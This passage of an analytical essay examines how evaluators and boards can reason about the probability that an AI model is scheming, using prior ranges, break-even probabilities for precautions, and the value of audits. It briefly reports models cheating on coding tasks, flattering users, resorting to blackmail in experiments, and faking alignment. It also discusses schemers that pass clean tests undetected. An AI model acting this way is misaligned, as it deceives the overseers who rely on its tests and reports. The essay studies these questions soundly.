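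She also can't get the 5% from CBI, because if she won't put an upper limit on c, the worst prior consistent with her beliefs sets c to 100%. An evaluator with a range of 1% to 30% for c will still have that range, or a slightly higher one, after any number of clean tests. To lower it, she needs a new instrument that can detect a concealed defect. If a clean result on that instrument favoured "no concealed defect" by 2.4 to 1, it would reduce a 5% probability of a concealed defect to 2.1%.

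### Ranges that never narrow

Philosophers have raised several objections to ranges. One is belief inertia, which affects a person who tries to be completely open-minded by giving a hypothesis a range of 0 to 100%. No evidence that is possible under both the hypothesis and its rival will ever change that range. Priors of 0 and 100% don't change, and since the posterior changes smoothly with the prior, every value in between is the posterior for some prior.

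Excluding only 0% and 100% from the range of priors doesn't help. Evidence of 1,000 to 1 against scheming reduces a prior of 99% to 9%, but a prior of 99.9999% only to 99.9%. If the range includes every prior short of certainty, some of them will still give a probability near 100% after any amount of evidence.

The statistician Peter Walley accepted this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that someone who starts with no opinion at all should expect to end with none, but that ranges slightly narrower than 0 to 100% can still lead to reasonable conclusions. For example, the same evidence turns a range of 1% to 99% into one of 0.001% to 9%. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that 0 to 100% is never a legitimate state of belief.

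Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that these replies give up the main reason for using ranges, which was to avoid claiming more than the evidence supports by including every prior compatible with it. But someone with little evidence would then have to include nearly every prior for nearly every claim, and she could never learn much about anything. To avoid this, she has to leave out some priors that her evidence doesn't exclude, which makes the choice of range largely subjective. Ranges then have much less advantage over a single, openly subjective prior. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that belief inertia isn't a problem for a large class of ranges.

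An evaluator with a range of 1% to 30% avoids belief inertia, since good evidence would move both ends of the range. But Vallinder's argument still applies to how the evaluator chose 1% and 30%.

### Ranges that widen

Learning something can also widen a range, which philosophers call dilation. The best-known example comes from Roger White. Suppose someone knows whether a model is scheming. They paint over the markings on a fair coin, then write "scheming" on one side and "not scheming" on the other, putting the true label on the heads side. They toss the coin, and it lands with "scheming" facing up. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

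Before seeing the label, the evaluator would have put the probability of heads at 50%. Now the coin is heads only if the model is scheming, so her probability of heads equals her probability of scheming, which ranges from 1% to 30%. If "not scheming" had landed face up, the range would have been 70% to 99%. In White's version, the person knows nothing about the statement on the coin, so her range for heads becomes 0 to 100% whichever side lands up. He objects that if she knows she will end up with that range, she should have it already.

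But each prior in the set behaves normally. Someone who puts scheming at 1% will, after looking at the coin, put heads at either 1% or 99%, with equal chances, so the average is 50%. The range looks strange because it leaves out the link between the label and the coin. An evaluator should therefore record each prior and how it changed, rather than only the lowest and highest numbers. Dilation still causes a practical problem, because a person who refuses any bet with a bad worst case might accept a bet on heads before looking at the coin and refuse it afterwards, whatever she saw. Dilation may not be unique to ranges. Eva and Stern argue in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion are rational under a much broader class of theories.

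Real evidence can also turn a single probability into a range when its direction is unclear. Suppose the evaluator puts the probability of scheming at exactly 10%, and the model remarks that it might be in a test. If she can't tell whether schemers make this remark half as often as aligned models or twice as often, her 10% becomes a range of 5% to 18%.

Widening can also be a useful warning. In work on robots, Zhao and colleagues use a set of priors defined by a range of estimates for how likely an event is and a range for how many observations each estimate is worth. Suppose the estimates run from 10% to 40%, and each is worth between 100 and 300 observations. If the event then happens 25 times in 100, the range narrows to between 14% and 36%. If it happens 80 times in 100, the range becomes 28% to 60%, which is wider than at the start. An operator who sees this knows that the earlier assumptions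 were probably wrong.

### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that no perfectly rational person would have a range, because nobody can give a good account of how to act on one. He imagines offering someone two bets in quick succession on whether it will rain tomorrow. She knows about both bets in advance, cares only about the money, and won't learn anything about the weather between them.

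| | If it rains | If it doesn't | Worth taking by itself if rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 | Less than 60% likely |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 | More than 40% likely |
| Both | Win $5 | Win $5 | Any probability |

Someone with a single probability for rain will always take at least one of the bets, because every number is below 60% or above 40%. But suppose someone's priors for rain range from 10% to 80%. Some of her priors favour bet A and others don't, so it seems she may refuse it, and the same is true of bet B. If she refuses both, she has turned down a certain $5.

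She could avoid this by acting on the midpoint of her range, 45%. Elga replies that this makes the range pointless. If her evidence didn't justify a probability of exactly 45%, it can't justify paying exactly $45 for a ticket that is worth $100 if it rains.

Or she could plan both choices together and rule out any plan that is certain to leave her worse off than another, such as refusing both bets. But once she has refused bet A, her plan requires her to take bet B, even though refusing A changed neither bet B nor her opinion about rain. It's hard to see why someone who cares only about money should let a past refusal determine whether she takes B. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who helped develop the theory of ranges, accepted that a rational person may refuse both.

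*A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud, 2013) offers a rule that gives the right answer for Elga's two bets, then constructs a more elaborate series that is harder for defenders of ranges to handle. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires, and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

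An evaluator can still report a range, because reporting a range doesn't involve making a bet. But a board that considers proposals one at a time and rejects each because of its own worst case could turn down two proposals that would have been certain to help if it had adopted them together.

### Choosing the ends

An evaluator who reports a range of priors from 1% to 30% has to explain why she left out 40%, but not why she favors 12% over 20%. This is often easier than defending a single prior, because she only needs reasons to exclude values.

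She can exclude priors that conflict with their holders' other beliefs, like the 1% from the colleague whose own figures for the three conditions implied at least 15%.

An evaluator can also use measurements to narrow her range. Suppose that researchers train 50 weaker models in the same way as the one in question, and none acquires an unintended long-term goal. If the true rate were above 5.8%, there would have been less than a 5% chance of finding no such goal in any of the 50. An evaluator who thinks that the stronger model is no more likely than the weaker ones to acquire such a goal, and that it can't scheme without one, could defend lowering the top of her range to about 6%. Someone who doubts the first assumption would keep the top at 30%, and the results from the 50 models can't show whether that assumption is true.

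Where an estimator has no measurements, she could use a range that covers every estimate an informed person defends. It would include Belrose and Pope's 0.1% and Carlsmith's 25%, once she had adjusted them to refer to the same kind of model. But such a range depends on who counts as informed, and it can only widen as she asks more people. Adding one expert who says 60% would more than double its upper end. She could leave out the most extreme answers, but then she would have to decide how many to drop.

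Some philosophers suggest that the ends of the range should themselves be vague. That may describe her opinion accurately, but a vague end near 30% is no easier to defend than an exact one against someone who says 50%.

The exact ends of a prior range matter much less when the evidence is strong. If the evidence favours alignment by 100 to 1, raising the top of the prior range for misalignment from 30% to 50% raises the top of the posterior range only from 0.4% to 1%. For an untestable hypothesis, an analyst should give a reason for each end of the prior range and report the range of likelihood ratios separately, so that readers can apply it to their own priors. The analyst may not need to settle either end of the prior range exactly if the same decision would be right throughout the range.

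## Deciding with a probability that rests on the prior

Suppose an evaluator tells a board that the probability of scheming is between 1% and 30%, and that no current test would narrow the range. The board still has to decide whether to release the model. Some critics say it should ignore numbers like these. Others think every choice relies on some estimate of the risk, even if nobody writes it down.

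### The case for ignoring the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't act on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They say that a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic needs comparable past cases, a reliable theory or a good forecasting record, and that nobody has any of these for AI extinction.

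We can't learn whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it by studying extinct animals, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents, which people have suggested as comparable cases. Theory works better for asteroids than for AI, because scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky. We have no comparable model of the future technology and politics that AI risk depends on.

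Someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections could be exaggerating tiny risks ten-thousandfold without anyone being able to tell from that record. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so he gives 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1% of events, and their scores on those events are nearly equal. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

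Without a way to choose between forecasters, we can't resolve their disagreements. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a reason they can examine, and that an expert's hunch isn't such a reason, even when stated as a percentage. This argument has much less force for a company deciding about its own model, and they accept that forecasts may help private decision makers. They also largely agree with Scott Alexander that it is fine in principle to give probabilities to events that can happen only once, but they think the evidence for these particular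 probabilities is too poor.

#### What a number is good for

Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that forecasts can be useful even when an event has no obvious reference class. In December 2021, forecasters on the site put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, while some newspapers were still arguing that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This is good evidence that people can forecast unusual events, but those forecasters received news daily and learned the answer within three months. An evaluator estimating the probability of a hidden goal may have neither advantage.

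Another of Hickman's examples supports the use of numbers, though she probably didn't intend it to. She imagines someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise that estimate to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The person gives such an attack a 1% chance. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to their current estimate, ten times the figure they gave. The numbers violate conservation of expected evidence, so at least one of them is wrong. Nobody could have found the mistake if the person had said only that the risk was tiny and that an attack would be worrying.

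The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that refusing to give a probability effectively means giving the risk no weight. Refusal often has that effect, but it doesn't have to. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 2%, a board acts as if the risk is above 2% when it takes the precaution and below 2% when it doesn't. A board that refuses to give a number still makes one of these choices, but without having considered which side of 2% the risk is on.

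Narayanan and Kapoor face a similar difficulty. They say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. They place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom. That may be a good rule for governments, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

### Numbers in place of arguments

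The philosopher David Thorstad objects to an argument he finds among people who give priority to the far future. Many of them rely on the hypothesis that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall by several orders of magnitude and stay low for perhaps a million years. If that is true, surviving this century would be enormously valuable. When critics ask for evidence, defenders often reply that the hypothesis deserves at least a "nontrivial" probability, such as 1%, and that 1% is enough when so much is at stake.

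Thorstad thinks the 1% is then being used in place of an argument. Someone could just as easily describe a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, which would also matter a great deal if it were likely. There are countless detailed stories about the future, and most must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another, so anyone who gives one of them 1% needs to justify that number.

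Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad criticises by name, replies that he meant the 1% only as an illustration. His point was that showing that a hypothesis is unlikely isn't enough to justify ignoring it. He also denies that Thorstad can treat his own low prior as the default and require only the other side to argue for its view.

The argument from rival stories is weaker against scheming than against a detailed account of the next million years, because scheming is a broad category with few main rivals, such as alignment, open misalignment and reward seeking. But someone who says the probability of scheming must be "at least 1%" still hasn't given a reason to choose 1% over 0.01%.

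#### A theory that fits everything

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a related complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They think a theory about how training shapes AI should make some predictions about existing models, and they can't find any that could turn out false. They don't expect Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a murderous superintelligence as evidence. Their objection is that the theory's defenders treat bad behavior as a sign of alien drives and good behavior as a friendly role the model learned in training.

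Barnett and colleagues also dispute the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares offer, which includes models that cheated on coding tasks, flattered users, or resorted to blackmail in experiments. People do all these things, so the critics think such behaviour fits a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives. The challenge is fair because bad behaviour supports the alien theory only if it's more likely under that theory than under its rival. One reader pointed out that human-like drives could still be dangerous in a very powerful system.

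Their best-known example is a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She may be generous, or she may be planning to poison everyone. Both hypotheses predict cookies, but without specific evidence of a plot, we rightly dismiss the second. They think we should, for the same reason, dismiss the idea that friendly AI models are hiding murderous motives.

In this example, though, the conclusion that the cookies are safe depends entirely on the prior. We know that poisoners are extremely rare among people who share food, because millions of people have shared food and we usually learned the outcome. If one co-worker in five were a poisoner, friendly behaviour wouldn't make the cookies safe to eat. Nobody has a similar record of capable AI models whose motives later became clear, so the example assumes the low prior that Barnett and colleagues would need to defend.

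They are right that friendly behaviour doesn't support the theory, but if both sides predict that behaviour equally well, it can't show that the theory is false either.

They also reject the claim that humanity will get only one chance to align superintelligent AI. They expect a long period in which AI can resist control in some situations but not others, and developers can find and fix problems, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This is a good reason to expect progress on faults that show up in use, but it's less reassuring about a patient schemer, which would show developers no faults to fix during that period.

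### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne try to make the disagreement easier to examine by asking how humanity might survive. They consider four ways it could survive the next few thousand years. Scientists may never manage to build extremely powerful AI, or the world may ban it. If someone does build it, its goals may not lead it to destroy humanity, or people may be able to detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to do so. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail, where destruction includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

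The table gives their examples of how different people might fill in the probabilities. Each probability assumes that the earlier ways of surviving have failed.

| | Technical barrier | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
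| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They conclude that the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is probably at least 5%. Suppose there's an 80% chance that a technical barrier or a ban prevents extremely powerful AI. Keeping the total risk below 5% then requires more than 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work in the remaining cases, since 20% × 25% = 5%. Whether 75% is too confident depends on how serious the obstacles to alignment and oversight are.

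Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen and colleagues' objections to alignment don't rule out even 90% confidence in it. One objection is that the goals of powerful AI will conflict with human goals. Svarc answers that countries have conflicting goals too, and someone who predicts that they will destroy humanity has to explain how. Another objection is that nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. Svarc replies that a father who wants enough money and influence to look after his children doesn't need to acquire as much as possible regardless of the effect on everyone else. Svarc also finds the evidence of failed alignment thin. Researchers designed many of the examples to show a model learning the wrong goal, and half of the entries in a spreadsheet of failures predate the training technique that Cappelen and colleagues were criticising.

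In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues say they never claimed that alignment was very unlikely, and each of their objections needs to lower the probability of alignment by only a few percentage points. They add that countries often deter each other with their strength, but people may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They also cite newer experiments in which leading models schemed or pretended to be aligned.

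This reply makes their case more modest. If the probability of extremely powerful AI is 20% and alignment has a 90% chance of succeeding, the risk is at most 2% before considering oversight. If alignment has a 60% chance of succeeding and oversight has a 25% chance of working when alignment fails, the risk is 6%. Listing the obstacles doesn't determine which of these figures to use.

The list of ways to survive may also be incomplete. Leonard Dung suggests that humanity might survive in a world with many powerful AIs, where aligned ones restrain the rest. Adding a fifth way to survive with a 50% chance of success would halve the moderate optimist's risk to 3.1%. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that they have missed much. By contrast, an estimate of scheming is too low if it leaves out a route to scheming.

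Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), welcomes the approach of assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways it might not. This approach requires optimists to do more of the explaining. But it doesn't change the calculation, because "alignment fails" is the same event whether someone lists it as a step towards disaster or as the loss of a way to survive.

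### The break-even probability

A board doesn't always need to resolve these disagreements. Suppose a model might cause a loss of $100 million, and a precaution costing $1 million would halve the expected loss. If p is the probability of the loss without the precaution, the precaution saves 0.5 × p × $100 million on average. It is worth taking if this is more than $1 million, which means p must be above 2%. More generally, for a cost C, a loss L and a precaution that removes a share r of the expected loss,

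p > C / (r × L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. The board can now ask whether the risk is above 2%, which is often easier than estimating the risk itself. If the plausible range is 5% to 30%, the precaution saves a net $1.5 million to $14 million, so everyone should accept it. If the range is 0.5% to 30%, the result ranges from a net cost of $0.75 million to a net saving of $14 million, so the choice depends on the prior.

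The table applies both ranges to three imaginary precautions against the same $100 million loss, considered one at a time.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of loss removed | Break-even | Risk of 5% to 30% | Risk of 0.5% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep better logs | $0.1 million | 50% | 0.2% | Take it | Take it |
| Add human review | $1 million | 50% | 2% | Take it | Depends on the prior |
| Delay release | $12 million | 80% | 15% | Depends on the prior | Depends on the prior |

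Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. If a precaution's other benefits outweigh its cost, its break-even probability is zero, and nobody has to estimate the risk before adopting the precaution. The reader who questioned their confidence added that policies should also be adequate if the risk is high. Better logs pass the test in the table at any risk above 0.2%, but would still leave half of the expected loss.

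#### Which probability goes in

The p in this formula is the probability of the loss, which may be much lower than the probability of scheming. For the evaluator who put scheming at 18%, the probability of the loss is 1.8% if one schemer in ten would cause it before someone stopped it and nothing else could cause it. This is just below the break-even for human review, although 18% is far above it.

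The board also needs to know how much difference the precaution would make. A single "probability of doom" doesn't measure this, and it may already factor in precautions that people are expected to take. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid that we would almost certainly deflect. The chance that it hits Earth is close to zero only because we plan to act, so it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection mission because the risk is low.

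The effect of a precaution against a hidden goal may be as hard to test as the goal itself. Human review may catch half of a model's careless mistakes but only a tenth of a scheming model's deliberate ones. If r, the share caught, falls from 50% to 10%, the break-even probability rises from 2% to 10%. An evaluator should therefore estimate r for the failure she is worried about, rather than take it from a trial on ordinary errors.

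#### When the range includes the break-even

If the risk of loss could be anywhere from 0.5% to 30%, the board needs another way to decide whether to pay for human review. It could compare how much it might regret each choice. If it pays for the review and the risk is 0.5%, it has wasted $0.75 million on average. If it declines and the risk is 30%, it has given up an average saving of $14 million. A board that wants to limit its largest possible regret should pay.

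That rule doesn't account for how likely either end of the range is, so both ends have to be defensible. Otherwise, someone could change the decision about an expensive precaution by insisting that 60% was also possible. The board could instead use a weighted average of the priors, provided it states who chose the weights. Either way, the minutes should record that the decision relied on a judgement and not on a test result.

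### Bostrom's wide span of risks

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a break-even probability to ask whether people alive today should want superintelligence. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it. With successful superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's chance of dying each year as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would mean living about 1,400 more years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

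(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. This is for a choice between launching now and never launching. The break-even depends heavily on how much longer and better life would become, as his general formula shows.

| Average years left after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |

Bostrom doesn't have to defend a particular probability of catastrophe here, because two people who put it at 5% and 80% could both accept his conclusion if they shared his assumptions about medicine and about what matters. Someone who expected only 20 extra years of life would disagree with him if they put the probability at 80%, but not if they put it at 5%.

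The prior matters more when people can also wait for better safety research. Bostrom considers many combinations of initial risk and rate of safety progress, and finds that it's usually best to launch as soon as possible when the initial risk is low, and often best to wait several years when it's higher. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour launching early, because people don't need to wait long if progress is fast and gain little by waiting if it's slow.

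A simplified calculation shows why. If people have an average of 40 years left, about 2.5% of them die each year. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and a year of research would cut it by a tenth, to 18%. The chance of a successful launch then rises from 80% to 82%, a relative increase of 2.5%, so waiting a year gains about as much as it loses. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people should wait about nine years for it to reach 20%, but if it starts at 5%, they shouldn't wait.

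So people with priors of 5% and 50% might agree that launching is better than never launching, but disagree by nine years about when to launch. They would also need to know how quickly the risk was falling. If researchers couldn't detect hidden goals, nine years of work might lower the risk from 50% to 20% or leave it unchanged, and they couldn't tell which from clean tests.

Bostrom's result also depends on counting only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out, for later work. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, objects to imposing the gamble on people who haven't agreed to it. He doesn't think anyone may give people a chance of a radically longer life if doing so carries a 95% probability that everyone dies, even if a calculation favours it. Narrowing the range of priors wouldn't answer this objection.

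### Paying for a better test

A board that can't agree on the risk could spend money arguing about the prior or testing the model. Testing is worth paying for only if some possible result would change what the board does.

The human review from the earlier example costs $1 million and has a break-even probability of 2%. Suppose a new instrument detects 60% of models that would cause the $100 million loss and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. The board can see the result before deciding whether to pay for the review. The table shows how much the instrument would save on average, before subtracting its own cost.

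| Risk before the test | After an alarm | After a clean result | Average saving from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.04% | $0 |
| 1% | 11% | 0.4% | $240,000 |
| 2% | 20% | 0.9% | $540,000 |
| 4% | 33% | 1.7% | $130,000 |
| 20% | 75% | 9.5% | $0 |

With a prior of 0.1%, the board would decline the review even after an alarm, and with a prior of 20%, it would pay for the review even after a clean result, so the test is worthless for this decision at either prior. The test is worth most at 2%, where the board is least sure what to do. Even a perfect test would save less than $1 million, because the board could always pay for the review without testing first.

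These figures require a single prior, but the board can also ask whether a test would settle a disagreement. One director might put the risk at 0.5% and another at 30%. To bring the second director below 2%, a clean result would have to be more than 21 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. To bring the first above 2%, an alarm would have to be just over 4 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. A test that caught 96% of dangerous models and raised false alarms on 5% of safe ones would meet both conditions, so the directors would agree about the review whatever the result.

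The audits in AuditBench aren't that good. The best tool found 86.6% of the planted behaviours in the easiest group of models. Even if it worked equally well on real hidden goals and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower the second director's probability only from 30% to 5.4%.

Discussing the prior takes less work than building a new instrument, but the forecasters who argued about AI risk for eight weeks disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start. Measuring one of the prior's inputs is more promising, for example by training weaker models in the same way and counting how many acquire long-term goals. This can be more useful than another test of the model itself, because a test that a schemer would always recognise and pass is almost useless for this decision. The two sides should agree on what each result would mean before they fund either kind of research, as with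 the agreed precursors of a catastrophe.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The break-even probability falls as the possible loss grows. For a precaution that costs $1 million and halves the loss, the break-even point is 2% when the loss is $100 million, 0.002% when it is $100 billion, and 2 in 100 million when it is $100 trillion. An evaluator who can't choose between 1% and 30% might easily say the risk is above 0.002%. But if she thought the hypothesis was extremely unlikely, she would have no way to tell 1 in 10 million from 1 in a billion, and with a $100 trillion loss, that difference would determine whether the precaution was worth taking.

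If she counts all the people who might ever live, the loss can become so large that almost any precaution seems worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. The traditional reply is that another god might punish believers. Similarly, a precaution might itself cause the disaster, perhaps by giving a careless developer time to take the lead.

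A tiny side effect can reverse the estimated benefit of a policy. Suppose a policy lowers the probability that all eight billion people die by 1 in 10 million, which saves 800 lives on average. If a side effect also raises that probability by 2 in 10 million, the policy causes 800 more deaths than it prevents, on average. Nobody can measure effects that small, so the evaluator has to guess the net change in probability and multiply it by eight billion lives. If the guess has the wrong sign, so does the estimate.

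One proposed solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Condorcet suggested about 1 in 100,000, Borel 1 in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton about 1 in 2,000 trillion. These thresholds span more than ten orders of magnitude, so choosing a threshold can matter as much as choosing the prior. A threshold also has odd consequences when many people take the same tiny risk, since each could ignore it even though together they would almost certainly cause a disaster.

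Most serious disagreements about scheming don't involve probabilities this small. Estimates between 0.1% and 25% are far above all three thresholds, and a precaution against scheming might remove a noticeable share of the risk. An evaluator can check whether she is in one of the unstable cases by multiplying and then dividing her probability by ten. If her decision changes, she should say so and look for a reason for her decision that doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

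### What "very low" means

Developers also have to report these judgements to people outside their companies. In 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, meaning autonomous actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

This wording gives no probability. A reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and a precaution that breaks even at 1 in 1,000 is worth taking at the first probability but not at the second. Readers can also disagree about whether a number is low. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%, which surprised experts. But readers who disagree about whether 15% is optimistic can still compare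 it with a break-even probability.

Anthropic's report also covers safeguards such as monitoring and the security of the model's parameters, so its conclusion is not an estimate of the probability that the model is scheming. A developer could reasonably call the risk of catastrophe very low while remaining unsure about a model's goals, if it thought the model was too weak or too closely watched to do much damage. A reader who wants a prior for a hidden goal would need a separate figure.

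METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are better evidence against careless behaviour than against patient scheming, so how much they should lower a reader's estimate of sabotage risk depends on which kind of misalignment the reader thinks most likely.

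By July, Anthropic was also using its assessment of one model to judge another. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company had judged an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, to pose "very low alignment risk". It describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5 and says Anthropic found no new worrying alignment properties. In effect, the judgement about Fable 5 became part of the prior for Opus 5.

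Rating a new model by comparing it with the previous one is sensible if the two are similar and the first judgement was sound. But if both had a hidden goal that the tests couldn't detect, the comparison would show no difference. Each model in a long series could receive a "very low" rating because the one before it did, and all of those ratings would still depend on the original prior.

Readers can also easily miss the scope of a rating. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that a later Anthropic risk report covered the company's models as of 15 July 2026, before it released Opus 5. These included an internal model slightly more capable overall than any the company had released. The report's misalignment section considered only the most catastrophic outcomes. Someone deciding whether to let Opus 5 manage a company's accounts couldn't simply reuse the report's conclusion,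 because both the model and the possible loss would be different.

A developer could make such a rating more useful by publishing the range of probabilities it means by "very low", the prior and likelihood ratios behind that range, and the break-even probability for each precaution it rejected. Suppose it put the risk of a $10 billion loss between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and rejected a $1 million precaution that would halve the loss. The precaution breaks even at a probability of 1 in 5,000, which is inside that range, so outsiders could see that the decision relied on the lower end and ask the developer why it had chosen that end.
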